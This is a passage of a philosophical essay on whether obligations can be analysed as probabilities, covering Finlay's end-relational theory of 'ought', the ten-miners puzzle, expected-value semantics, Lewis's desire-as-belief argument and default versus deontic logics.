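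Most linguists follow Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "ought" depends on a set of possible worlds and a ranking of them from better to worse. The ranking may come from a law, an ideal or somebody's desires. Finlay (2016), in *Ought of order*, argues that using such a ranking to analyse English words like "ought" was a mistake, and analyses "ought" in terms of "most" instead.

### The bus and the taxi

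An example shows an obvious problem with Finlay's formula. Suppose 100 people travel to a meeting. Ninety take the bus, and 60% of them arrive on time. Ten take a taxi, and 90% of them arrive on time.

| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Taxi | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Given that a traveller arrived on time, the probability that she took the bus is 54/63, or about 0.86. The formula therefore implies that she ought to take the bus in order to arrive on time. But the taxi is the better means, and the bus has the higher probability only because far more travellers take it.

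Finlay noticed that his definition seems to get things "the wrong way around". We want to know how likely the end is given the means, but the formula compares how likely the means are given the end. He solves this by leaving out of C anything about which means a person is likely to choose, so that every option starts with the same probability. He calls this symmetry of choice. In the example, 50 travellers would then take the bus and 50 a taxi. 30 bus passengers and 45 taxi passengers would arrive on time, so the probability of a taxi, given arrival on time, would be 45/75, or 0.6.

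This works in general because of Bayes' theorem:

P(means | end) = P(end | means) × P(means) / P(end).

P(end) is the same whichever means we consider. If P(means) is also the same for all, then the means that is most likely given the end is the one that makes the end most likely. In *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, Finlay (2009) illustrates this with Jorja, a girl who wants to skip school. Pretending to be ill works with probability 0.9, and pretending to be tired with probability 0.1. If we have no idea which she will try, and hear in the evening that she got away with it, we should be 90% sure that she pretended to be ill.

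Finlay defends setting the probabilities equal by arguing that a person giving advice treats the decision as still open, so she has no use for information about what the other person will probably choose. This seems right, since it would be odd to advise someone to take the bus because people like him usually take it.

But the solution concedes a good deal. It keeps the two success rates and throws away the 90 and the 10, which were the only figures about how people behave. The 0.6 is not the frequency of anything that these travellers did. So on Finlay's theory, too, what people ought to do is independent of how many of them do it. (A similar base-rate problem arises for anyone who conditions a language model on high reward, because the model is already likelier to produce some outputs than others.)

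It would be simpler to say that people ought to take the means that makes the end most likely. Finlay prefers the roundabout version because it gives "ought" the same meaning in advice as in weather forecasts. But Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons*, finds the roundabout version counterintuitive. Even if the two versions always agree about which acts people ought to do, they may not mean the same thing. Evers does not think being counterintuitive refutes the theory, since most philosophical theories have some surprising consequences.

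### Means that are hard to carry out

Evers also found a gap in symmetry of choice. Suppose a helicopter gets 99% of its passengers to the meeting on time, but only one in 100 people who try to get a seat succeeds. If 100 people try for the helicopter and another 100 take the bus, about one helicopter passenger and 60 bus passengers arrive on time. Someone who arrives on time is therefore much more likely to have taken the bus, although the helicopter is more reliable for anyone who gets a seat.

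Finlay replied that we should assume people are equally likely to *carry out* each means, not equally likely to try to. The helicopter then ranks highest. But "you ought to win the lottery", said to someone who wants to be rich, would be true only if we pretended that winning was as likely as the other ways of getting rich. Evers suspects that the sentence is false, and that the true one is "you ought to *try* to win the lottery". He treats this as a slight worry. It matters more for the traveller, because advice to take a helicopter that she almost certainly can't board is useless to her.

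The theory explains the difference between "ought" and "must" well. Finlay imagines a person choosing between three doors, where the chance of survival is 0 for door A, 0.3 for door B and 0.5 for door C. If the person is equally likely to choose each door, then given survival, the probability that they chose C is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and the probability that they chose B is 0.375. So someone who wants to live ought to choose C, but doesn't have to, because they could also survive by choosing B. Without door B, everyone who survives has chosen C, so someone who wants to live must choose C.

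On the other hand, agglomeration fails again, because the most likely option need not be certain. Suppose either of two drugs alone cures a patient with probability 0.8, taking both cures her with probability 0.4, and taking neither never cures her. If all four options are initially equally likely, then, given a cure, the probabilities are 0.4 for the first drug alone, 0.4 for the second alone and 0.2 for both. The probability that a cured patient took each drug is therefore 0.6. The formula implies that, in order to recover, she ought to take the first drug and she ought to take the second, but taking both would halve her chance of recovery compared with taking one. Finlay could reply that the proper alternatives are the four complete options. The verdict then depends on how we list the alternatives, and the formula doesn't specify how to list them.

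### Moral "oughts" that name no end

Most moral statements don't mention an end, but Finlay thinks they have one that the speaker leaves unsaid. "Citizens ought not to condone their government's practising torture" might be short for "In order that innocent people do not suffer, citizens ought not to condone it". Statements about law, etiquette and prudence have other ends. The theory therefore easily explains how a person can have a legal duty to do one thing and a moral duty to do another. The two "ought" statements don't contradict each other, because they are about probabilities under different conditions.

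The harder question is why people say such things to someone who doesn't care about the end. If Max doesn't want to evade arrest, we stop telling him to mingle with the crowd. But we go on telling Grover that he ought to brush his teeth more often even after he says he doesn't care about his health.

Finlay's answer relies on how conversation works. A speaker can normally leave an end unsaid only if everyone present shares it. If she leaves it unsaid when they plainly don't, she is talking as if they did, and her listeners understand this as a demand that they should. He compares it to a parent responding to a belch by saying "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" The sentence is worded as a description of the family's habits, but the parent is using it to demand better behaviour.

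On Finlay's account, a moral "ought" expresses a probability, and its force comes from the demand that accompanies it. He would agree that a person could understand the probabilities perfectly and feel no obligation, because he thinks this force isn't part of the word's meaning.

Ultimate ends are harder to fit, because "Suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" doesn't seem to be advice about how to achieve anything else. Finlay suggests that the end may be the thing recommended, so that the sentence means "In order that innocent people do not suffer, they ought not to suffer". This is trivially true, because anything has probability 1 given itself. He replies that people often use trivial truths to make a point, as in "a fact is a fact". Evers, in *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language*, adds that this reading allows for acts that are required for their own sake, since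 it can be true that people ought to do something in order that they do it.

The problem is that this works for every act. "In order that a man commits murder, he ought to commit murder" is as true as the sentence about suffering, because the probability is 1 in both cases. Any difference between the two must come from what people demand of each other, or from some fact about which ends are worth having.

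### How much does a reason weigh?

Evers raises a different objection, about reasons. It seems that a person ought to do something if and only if she has more reason to do it than to do anything else. A theory of "ought" should therefore fit with some theory of how much reasons weigh.

The natural way to extend Finlay's theory is to say that a fact is a reason for an act if it explains why the act makes an end more likely. In Evers's example from pool, chalk stops the cue tip from slipping. That is a reason to use chalk because it explains why a player who chalks her cue is more likely to pocket the ball. The more the reasons for an act raise the probability of the end, the more they weigh. This gives the right results as long as there is only one end. With symmetry of choice, the act that makes the end most likely is both what the player ought to do and what she has most reason to do.

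Defining "ought" as "likely, given an end" fails when there are two ends. Suppose a man has promised to collect a friend's child from school at four. A taxi will get him there on time with probability 0.9, and the bus with probability 0.6. He would also like to finish his crossword, which he will do with probability 0.99 on the bus and 0.2 in the taxi. The promise matters more than the crossword, but the probabilities don't measure this. If they did, the crossword would be the weightier reason, because 0.99 is higher than 0.9.

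Finlay could reply that people compare two ends by looking to a further one, such as their long-term happiness. Evers doubts that there is always a further end, and gives the example of a conflict between prudence and morality. Even where there is one, the two reasons may not raise its probability in proportion to their apparent weight. Combining the two ends into one doesn't help either, because a strong reason to pursue one end may not help achieve the other, and some ends can't be achieved together.

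Finlay suggested using expected utility, which multiplies the probability of each end by how much the person cares about it and adds the results. If the man cares about the promise ten times as much as about the crossword, the taxi scores 10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2, or 9.2, and the bus scores 6.99, so he has most reason to take the taxi. But Evers (2011), in *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, points out that this doesn't restore the link with "ought", because the man ought to take the bus in order to finish the crossword, however little he cares about crosswords.

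The link would return if maximising expected utility were always the end. Evers gives two reasons why Finlay would not want this. First, if only one act maximises expected utility, then people do that act in every world where they achieve the end, so "ought" turns into "must". Second, moral statements would be partly about the speaker's preferences. The philosopher Richard Joyce had objected to relativist theories that a judge at Nuremberg who condemned the war criminals "by our moral standards" would have caused a scandal. Finlay had answered that on his theory the judge would be talking about human wellbeing, not about whose standard it was. He would have to give up that answer if satisfying the speaker's preferences were the end.

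Evers recommends that Finlay give up the strict link. People usually say that someone ought to do a thing only when they care more about it than about the alternatives, so a listener can normally infer where the speaker thinks the balance of reasons lies. That inference depends on why people say such things rather than on what "ought" means. He adds that ordinary people hardly ever talk about "the balance of reasons", so there is little evidence that the link is any stricter. In his thesis he still concludes that Finlay's is the best theory of normative language for anyone who thinks there are no objective normative facts.

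That seems a fair assessment of the theory as an account of language. But the loss is serious for modelling obligations, because people who ask what they ought to do are often trying to find out how much an end matters.

### Does the end bring the norm back in?

Finlay's definition avoids the circularity that Kanger's may have. "Arriving on time" doesn't presuppose any duty, and anyone can test whether taking a taxi makes it more likely. Finlay also accepts that a murderer who wants to escape detection ought to use poison, if that is the most reliable method, and a person can say so without approving of murder. For statements of this kind, he plausibly meets Hume's challenge.

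But there is a different "ought" for every end. To arrive on time, the traveller ought to take a taxi, and to save money, she ought to take the bus. No probability determines which of these she should act on. Some ends are also normative themselves, as in Finlay's example of a judge who has to pass a death sentence to fulfil his duty. If the end is that everyone has done everything required, we are back to d and still have to say what is required.

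Norms can also enter through the list of alternatives. Max's surest way of evading arrest might be to kill himself, but nobody would conclude that he ought to. Finlay replies that the speaker probably has a narrower end in mind, namely that Max escapes unharmed, or that the context excludes immoral and self-destructive options. He calls an alternative relevant if it is relevant to the conversation, and he thinks we can define this without normative words. Perhaps we can, but the people in the conversation exclude those options because they think them wrong or terrible, and they do so before anyone compares probabilities.

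The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no descriptive definition of "good" could succeed, because for any such definition it still makes sense to ask whether the thing described is good. Finlay thinks that it doesn't make sense to ask the equivalent question about means to an end. He can't conceive of an act that he ought to do for the sake of an end but that makes the end no more likely than his other options would. This is plausible, but a traveller who accepts that a taxi is the best way to get to a meeting on time can still ask whether she ought to go to the meeting at all.

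Finlay answers that she would be asking about some further end. He considers Cepheus, the mythical king who had to choose between his kingdom and his daughter, and supposes that these are the king's only two ends. If Cepheus asks which he ought to choose, the question can't be about either end, and he has no third. Finlay accepts that Cepheus therefore has no intelligible question about what he ought to do, and can only decide what he is going to do. Anyone who thinks Cepheus could decide wrongly needs a norm that ranks the two ends, and a probability given either end can't provide one.

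## Can an obligation depend on probabilities without being one?

A probability can measure how sure someone is that she has an obligation, without measuring the obligation itself. It can also measure the risks that make one act right and another wrong.

### Being 90% sure of a duty

In *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms* (2023), the computer scientists de Wit, Doder and Meyer built a logic for stating how likely it is that a duty exists, such as a chance of at least 90% that people in a library have to be quiet. They have in mind somebody who is still learning the norms of a place. One visitor to a library might conclude from watching people that talking is forbidden, while another might see people chatting at the checkout counter and conclude that it isn't.

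The language has two kinds of formula. Deontic formulas are those of standard deontic logic, such as Oq for "it is obligatory to be quiet". Probability formulas compare the probabilities of deontic ones. If w(Oq) is the probability that Oq is true, then the statement about the library is

w(Oq) ≥ 0.9.

One can also write that quiet is at least twice as likely to be obligatory as switching off phones. But O can't go in front of a probability formula, so the language can't express "people ought to be 90% sure of this".

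A model consists of several states, each with a probability. Each state contains an actual world and the ideal alternatives to it, and Oq is true in a state if people are quiet in all of those alternatives. w(Oq) is the sum of the probabilities of the states where Oq is true. In de Wit and colleagues' example, four states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and quiet is obligatory in all but the last, so w(Oq) is 0.9.

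We can't infer from this number how often people are quiet. In the state with probability 0.5, people are quiet in both ideal alternatives but not in the actual world, so the probability that they are quiet is at most 0.5. If they are also noisy in the other three states, that probability is 0, but w(Oq) is still 0.9. We could also describe a library where everyone is certain to be quiet but nobody is obliged to be quiet.

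The logic also avoids the threshold rule's problem with combining obligations. If a new nurse finds a list of ten tasks, is 95% sure that each is part of her job, and has independent doubts about them, she is only about 60% sure that all ten are. But in every state where each task is obligatory, so is doing all ten. The 60% measures her confidence that all ten tasks are her duties and does not weaken any of those duties.

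De Wit and colleagues proved that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that a formula can be proved from them exactly when it is true in every model. The logic is also decidable, so a computer can always find out whether a formula could be true, by turning it into linear inequalities and checking whether they have a solution. The memory required grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the formula, and the same is true of deontic logic without probabilities.

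A second, richer logic can also represent people's uncertainty about each other's uncertainty. For example, one visitor might be 90% sure that another assigns a probability of at most 0.2 to there being a duty to be quiet. Neither logic specifies where these probabilities should come from. Both also have the older system's problem with Chisholm's puzzle, though de Wit and colleagues note that a logic of conditional obligation could replace the deontic half.

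People can also know exactly what a rule says and be unsure whether it applies. Riveret, Oren and Sartor (2020), in *A Probabilistic Deontic Argumentation Framework*, discuss a park that bans vehicles except in an emergency. Some sensors suggest that a vehicle has entered, and others that there may be an emergency. Suppose the probability of a vehicle is 0.8, the probability of an emergency is 0.3, and the two are independent. The ban is then in force with probability 0.7, and someone has broken it with probability 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Someone deciding whether to send an officer needs the probability that the ban has been broken, while a driver deciding whether to enter needs the probability that it is in force.

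### Ten miners in two shafts

A well-known case suggests that a person who isn't sure what she ought to do shouldn't always do whatever is most probably right. Ten miners are trapped together, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers can block one shaft, which keeps it dry but sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts partly flood and one miner drowns.

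| | Miners in A (0.5) | Miners in B (0.5) | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

It seems clear that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Yet they know that this won't be the best act in hindsight, because blocking the correct shaft would have saved all ten. The probability that blocking neither is best is 0, while the probability is 0.5 for blocking A and the same for B. If the rescuers followed a rule of doing what is most probably best, they would block one of the shafts at random and risk all ten lives.

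Even with better evidence, the rule fails unless that evidence is very strong. Blocking A saves 10 × P(A) miners on average, where P(A) is the probability that the miners are in A, and this exceeds nine only if P(A) is above 0.9. At 0.8, blocking A is probably the best act, but it saves only eight on average.

The case is awkward for standard deontic logic too. The philosopher Schwarz observes in a blog post that the best worlds the rescuers can't rule out are plausibly those in which they block the miners' shaft. If those are the ideal worlds, leaving both shafts open is forbidden. Finlay's formula gives the same result if the end is that all ten survive. If the end is that at least nine survive, and the three options start out equally likely, the probability of having blocked neither shaft, given that end, is 0.5, against 0.25 for each of the other options. That is the right answer, but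 it depends on someone choosing nine rather than ten survivors as the end.

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, use the miners to raise a problem about logic. These sentences all sound true:

1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.

It seems to follow that either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, but we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Y" from "if X, then Y" and "X", is not always valid when "Y" contains an "ought". They reject other solutions, including the idea that "ought" is ambiguous.

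Their explanation is that "ought" depends on a body of information. When we say "if the miners are in A", we add this to what we know for the sake of argument, and with that knowledge we ought to block A. The miners' actually being in A doesn't by itself add to what we know. Some logicians similarly hold that a conditional duty becomes a plain duty only once its condition is settled, though here the condition has to be known. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that one can solve the puzzle and keep modus ponens, so the case for making "ought" depend on information is stronger than the case against modus ponens. In *Miners and modals*, Boylan shows that the predictive "should" has its own version of the puzzle, and argues that a probabilistic treatment solves both.

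Kolodny and MacFarlane treat information as a set of known facts, without probabilities. Cariani (2016), in *Deontic Modals and Probabilities*, thinks this is too coarse. His example has a rescuer choosing between two pills, but the numbers are the same as in the miners case, so we can put his points in terms of shafts. If the rescuers learn for certain that the miners are in A, they ought to block A. If they instead get evidence that makes this 99% likely, blocking A saves 9.9 miners on average and again seems right. It would be odd to explain the first change in what they ought to do by the information and the second by something else.

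Kolodny and MacFarlane hold that what people ought to do changes only if what they know changes. On their view, the 99% would matter only because of some known fact behind it, such as the result of a reliable test. Cariani replies that even if this is true, a theory of meaning may still use probabilities, just as chemists explain things in chemical terms although chemical facts may depend on physical ones. He also points to advice like "If it is likely that they will attack on the right, you should concentrate your defence there", where the condition is about a probability.

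### The most probable moral view

The miners' rescuers agree about what matters and are unsure only of the facts. Someone may instead be unsure which moral view is true. A simple policy is then to act on the view she finds most probable.

Suppose a woman is 60% sure that eating meat is harmless and 40% sure that it is gravely wrong. She likes the bean stew almost as much as the steak, and the stew is acceptable on both views. If she acts on the more probable view, she may order the steak. Like blocking shaft A, this looks reckless because it ignores how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

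The policy also depends on how we count views. Say she is 40% confident that eating meat is fine, 30% that it is wrong because animals suffer, and 30% that it is wrong because animals have rights. The most probable view permits the steak, so the policy does too, even though she thinks it 60% likely that eating it is wrong. If we count the two objections as one view, the policy forbids it.

She could maximise expected moral value instead, as the rescuers maximise the expected number of lives saved. But the rescuers can count lives whichever shaft the miners are in, and she has no common unit for comparing moral views. One view might measure wrongness by suffering, while another holds that a violated right can't be measured that way. An extreme view could also decide what she does even if she gives it very little credence. If she gives a credence of 0.001 to a view on which picking a flower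 is as bad as killing a million people, the expected badness of picking one equals that of killing a thousand.

So the simpler policy has at least the advantage of never requiring her to compare wrongs across views. I don't think that justifies it in cases like the steak, where one option is permissible on every view and she gives up almost nothing by choosing it.

### Does "ought" mean "has the highest expected value"?

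Some theorists build expected value into the meaning of "ought". Cariani, who once developed such a theory himself and now argues against the whole approach, lists Lou Goble's work of 1996 and Daniel Lassiter's of 2011 among the others. To calculate the expected value of A, we take the worlds where A is true and average their values, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

EV(A) = Σ v(w) × P(w | A),

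where w ranges over those worlds and v(w) is the value of w. On one version of the theory, A ought to be the case if EV(A) is higher than the expected value of every relevant alternative. The context of the conversation supplies v, which might be the number of miners saved or somebody's progress in a game of chess.

The theory gives the right results in the miners case. Blocking neither has the highest expected value at even odds. If we suppose that the miners are in A, the probabilities change and blocking A has an expected value of 10, so the conditional sentences are true as well.

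It also avoids the threshold rule's problem with rare acts. Because the formula takes A as given, it makes no difference how seldom people play the oboe, only what happens when they do. Closure can fail too, which helps with Ross's paradox about the letter. Suppose posting the letter is worth 10, leaving it in a drawer is worth 0, and burning it is a disaster worth −1,000. If she posts it with probability 0.96 and burns it with probability 0.01, the expected value of "posts or burns" is

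(0.96 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000) / 0.97 ≈ −0.4.

That is worse than leaving the letter in the drawer. So she ought to post it, and it doesn't follow that she ought to post it or burn it. (Other versions of the theory restore closure, for those who want it.)

Cariani's main objection concerns people who don't believe in maximising expected value. Suppose John is extremely cautious and thinks that everyone should choose the option with the least bad worst case. Even when the miners are 99% likely to be in shaft A, he thinks that the rescuers should block neither shaft. He might know that blocking A saves more miners on average. But according to the theory, his belief that they should block neither shaft is a belief that blocking neither has the highest expected value.

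A defender could say that John's caution is part of his values, so a risky rescue is worth less to him. Cariani answers by taking away the safe option. Suppose the rescuers must block one shaft or the other. At even odds John has no preference, and neither does Will, who believes in maximising expected value. The theory must therefore give the two options equal expected values for both men. Then the rescuers learn that the miners are 99% likely to be in A. Will thinks they should block A, but John still has no preference, because the worst case is ten deaths either way. The theory can't represent this disagreement, because the options started out equal and the new probability raises the expected value of blocking A above that of blocking B for both men. One could change John's values whenever the odds change, but the evidence is about where the miners are, and John cares about their lives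 as much as before.

Another objection uses an event with probability 0. Zara throws an infinitely fine dart at a line from 0 to 1, and every point is equally likely. Jeff wins a million dollars if he raises his right hand and the dart lands exactly on π/4. He wins nothing if he raises his left. Both options have an expected value of 0, yet he should clearly raise his right hand, because doing so can't turn out worse and might turn out better.

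Cariani's alternative replaces the average with a list of priorities, which may mention probabilities. For the miners, he would use priorities like these:

- If we do this, at least nine people survive with probability 0.9 or more.
- If we do this, ten people survive with probability 0.8 or more.

One option is at least as good as another if it meets every priority that the other meets. Something ought to be the case if it is true under all the top-ranked options. At even odds, blocking neither shaft meets the first priority, and blocking either one meets none. At 99%, blocking A meets both. For John, the priorities are "it is guaranteed that nine people survive" and "it is guaranteed that ten people survive", and blocking neither shaft still ranks highest. For Jeff, the priority can be that winning is possible.

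The theory is flexible because the priorities can be almost anything, and Cariani admits that he chose the figures for the rescue somewhat arbitrarily. The priorities can also fail to settle which option is best. If the miners are 85% likely to be in A, blocking A meets only the second priority and blocking neither meets only the first. Neither option outranks the other, so the theory implies only that the rescuers ought not to block B. Blocking neither has the higher expected value, at 9 against 8.5 for blocking A.

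Cariani leaves this open deliberately, because he wants the meaning of "ought" to be compatible with any coherent theory of how to choose. He seems right about John, who is too cautious but isn't misusing a word. His objections therefore count against defining "ought" in terms of expected value, but someone can accept them and still hold, as a claim about what is right, that everyone ought to maximise expected value. On either theory, what the rescuers ought to do depends both on the odds and on values or priorities that somebody has to supply.

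### Is the value of an act the probability that it is good?

Those values might themselves be probabilities. If the value of an act were the probability that it is good, obligations that depend on probabilities and values would depend only on probabilities.

David Lewis, in *Desire as belief*, an article first published in 1988, attacked a proposal of this kind. He was defending the view, associated with Hume, that people are moved to act entirely by their desires. His opponents thought that believing something to be good could amount to wanting it. Lewis turned this into an equation, in which V(A) is how much a rational person values A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her credence:

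V(A) = P(A is good).

The clearest form of his argument comes from a sequel of 1996. It needs the following assumptions.

1. The equation holds for every rational person, both before and after she learns something new.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how much she values A. This is called invariance.
3. When she learns something, her new credences are her old ones conditional on what she has learned.
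4. "A is good" stands for the same proposition throughout.

Suppose she learns that A is true. The equation implies that she now values A at P(A is good | A). Invariance implies that she still values it at P(A is good). These two probabilities must be equal, so A and "A is good" are independent.

They may start out that way. Let A be the proposition that the council builds a new bridge, and suppose a resident has no idea whether the council will build it or whether it would be good.

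| | The bridge is good | The bridge is not good |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council doesn't build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The probability that the bridge is good is 1/2, both overall and given that the council builds it. Then a reliable friend tells her that the council rejects only good bridges, so either the council will build this one, or it is good, or both. This rules out the bottom right cell, where the council rejects a bad bridge, and the other three cells now have a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that the bridge is good rises to 2/3, but given that the council builds it, the probability is (1/3) / (2/3), which is still 1/2.

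The equation implies that the resident values the bridge at 2/3 now and would value it at 1/2 on learning that the council will build it. Invariance rules out that change. Lewis kept invariance and the usual rule for updating credences, and gave up the equation. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) add that requiring the two sides to be only nearly equal, or only proportional, doesn't help, because new evidence can drive them far apart.

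Huw Price replied to Lewis in 1989 with a different equation, V(A) = P(A is good | A). The resident then values the bridge at 1/2 all along, and the contradiction disappears. Campbell (2017) reports in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* that Lewis took this to be equivalent to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Lewis had no proof against this equation, but he thought it committed his opponents to more than they wanted, since every rational person would have to desire the same ultimate good. The equation also has the familiar form of the probability of an end given a means. Because the end is defined as good, the definition of G already contains the norm, as the ideal condition *d* did.

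Campbell thinks the table begs the question. He argues that if Lewis's equation is true, the probability that A is good must equal the probability that something good happens, given A. The probability of "The bridge is good" would then already be conditional on the bridge being built, so no evidence could separate the two probabilities. Lewis had argued elsewhere that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional one, which would rule out the proposition Campbell needs. Campbell replies that those results are controversial, and that appealing to them would in any case be a new argument.

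Hájek and Pettit reject the assumption that "A is good" always stands for the same proposition. If "the bridge is good" means "I approve of the bridge", it is about a different attitude when a different person says it, and perhaps when the same person says it after a change of mind. "Right" may work similarly. If the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences, what counts as right changes with her credences. Lewis had foreseen this move and called it "too easy", because one can always find some proposition with the required probability, and nothing makes it a proposition about objective goodness. The move also makes disagreement harder to explain, since two residents who argue about the bridge would each be reporting their own approval, and both reports could be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they are alike would still treat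 such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, question invariance. They split each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and consider a person whose credences about the two are independent. No purely factual discovery can change her view of what is good, so the equation and invariance can both hold for purely factual propositions. The friend's remark causes trouble because it mixes facts with values. After such a remark, whether the council builds the bridge is evidence about whether the bridge is good, so learning that it will be built should change how much the resident values it. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument works only where invariance is implausible.

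This is a convincing answer to Lewis, but a person who kept facts and values entirely apart in her credences could never learn what is good from what other people do. The visitor who watches readers in a library to find out whether she has to be quiet relies on the kind of correlation that this separation rules out.

Rejecting invariance does not save the original equation either. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) show that invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using. But they also refute, without assuming invariance, every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness.

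Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already recommended that both sides instead accept that a rational person values things according to their *expected* goodness. This thesis is consistent with decision theory, but it requires a measure of how good each outcome is as well as how likely it is. A pill that is certain to relieve a headache is more likely to do some good than an operation with an even chance of saving a life, but a dying patient would still choose the operation.

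## What separates a broken rule from a failed prediction?

Computer scientists call a rule of the form "if A, then normally B" a default. "Birds fly" is a default, and penguins don't refute it. Defaults are descriptive, but their logic is much closer to the logic of obligation than the threshold rule is.

### Normal worlds and good worlds

In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor rank possible states of the world by how normal they are. "If A, then normally B" is true when B holds in all the most normal states where A holds. The test for a conditional obligation is the same, but with the *best* states instead of the most normal ones. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, therefore calls such logics of obligation the "deontic cousin" of default logics. *Five faces of minimality* (1993)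 puts both into one framework with three other kinds of reasoning, but notes that some differences remain.

The philosopher Ernest Adams took the default "If A, then normally B" to mean roughly that P(B | A) is high, but he set no threshold. On his definition, a set of defaults entails another if we can bring the probability of the conclusion as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the premises high enough.

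Lehmann and Magidor show how to get such probabilities from a ranking. We choose a small number ε, give each rank ε times the total probability of the next more normal rank, and divide each rank's probability equally among its states. The example below uses a single bird and sets ε to 0.01.

| | Rank | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not a penguin, flies | 0 (most normal) | 0.9900 |
| Not a penguin, doesn't fly | 1 | 0.00495 |
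| Penguin, doesn't fly | 1 | 0.00495 |
| Penguin, flies | 2 | 0.0001 |

The probability that the bird flies is about 0.990. Given that it is a penguin, the probability that it doesn't fly is 0.00495 / 0.00505, or about 0.980. If we reduce ε to 0.001, the two figures rise to 0.999 and 0.998, and both approach 1 as ε approaches 0.

This reading solves the nurse's problem with her ten tasks. If she omits each task with probability at most δ, she omits at least one with probability at most 10δ, and we can make δ as small as we need. Rašković, Ognjanović and Marković get the same result in *A Probabilistic Approach to Default Reasoning*. They read a default as a conditional probability infinitely close to 1, meaning at least 1 − 1/n for every positive whole number n, so ten infinitely small risks add up to a risk that is still infinitely small. They prove that any finite set of defaults leads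 to exactly the same conclusions in their logic as in system P, the usual core of rules for default reasoning. Their logic also allows for worlds where a default fails, so it doesn't imply that whatever ought to happen does happen.

We could turn a ranking by goodness into numbers in the same way, by giving better worlds more weight. A world where every driver keeps to 30 might then get 0.99, even though nobody has ever seen it happen. The numbers would satisfy Kolmogorov's rules, as the weights of the hundred cars did, but they wouldn't measure how likely anything was. If they did measure what drivers do, they would exclude widely broken duties, as the threshold rule did.

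### Asparagus and penguins

Parent discusses an example by the philosopher John Horty that shows where the likeness ends. It has three rules of etiquette.

1. Don't eat with your fingers.
2. Put your napkin on your lap.
3. If you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers.

A child who is served asparagus should set aside the first rule and keep the second. Similarly, someone who learns that a bird is a penguin should stop expecting it to fly but still expect it to have wings. (It is surprisingly hard to get a logic to do this. Lehmann and Magidor admit that under their own method an exceptional class doesn't inherit the other typical properties, so the penguin would lose its wings too.)

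Suppose we rank worlds only by how good they are. Rule 1 implies that nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds. Rule 3 implies that people do eat with their fingers in the best worlds where they are served asparagus. So nobody is served asparagus in the best worlds, and it follows that nobody ought to be served it. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. The same argument is a good one when it is about what normally happens. Birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, so birds normally aren't penguins. The argument works here because an exception to what normally happens has to be unusual, but an exception to a rule about what ought to happen doesn't have to be bad.

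Parent solves this by ranking worlds twice, once by normality and once by goodness, and counting failures differently in each ranking. A penguin is less normal than a sparrow, and a penguin that flies with artificial wings is even less normal. But someone who eats asparagus with her fingers does nothing worse than someone who eats soup with a spoon, because the rule about asparagus suspends the general rule against eating with fingers. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) also uses two rankings, and determines what normally ought to be done by comparing the goodness of only the most normal worlds.

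### Exceptions and violations

The asparagus case is an exception to a rule, which differs from a violation. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example of each. In its example of a violation, people ought not to kill, but someone who kills ought to kill gently. In its example of an exception, people ought not to kill a dog called Fido, but if Fido is attacking a child, they ought to kill him. In both examples, the second rule covers a special case and requires something that the first rule forbids. Yet a person who kills Fido to save the child breaks no duty, while someone who kills gently still breaks the duty not to kill.

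Parent uses three conditions to tell such cases apart. One rule overrides another if people can't satisfy both, the overriding rule applies in narrower circumstances, and people in those circumstances could still do what the other rule requires. The rule about the attacking dog meets all three, since a bystander could let Fido live even while he attacks. The rule about gentle killing fails the last condition, because nobody can kill and also comply with "don't kill".

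Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, say that an exception cancels a duty, whereas a violation only overshadows it. Van der Torre (1994), in *Violated obligations in a defeasible deontic logic*, had already rejected the suggestion that puzzles like Chisholm's are simply about exceptions.

Some logicians treated duties like predictions, and in their systems a duty disappeared as soon as someone violated it. Parent mentions regulations that forbid a holiday cottage to have a fence. If the duty lapses once the fence is up, an inspector cannot record that the owner has broken the rules. The regulations may also require any fence that does go up to be white. As in Chisholm's puzzle, this takes more than a division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. The approach in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) needs at least three levels, with no fence at the top,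 then a white fence, then a fence of any other colour.

Duties modelled as probabilities can disappear, as they do in some logics. Once we learn that a driver is speeding, the probability that she is keeping to the limit is 0, but she still has a duty to keep to it. We could keep the earlier estimate that she was 95% likely to comply, but this would only measure how surprising her speeding was. It is far more surprising when a particular person wins the lottery, and the winner hasn't broken any rule.

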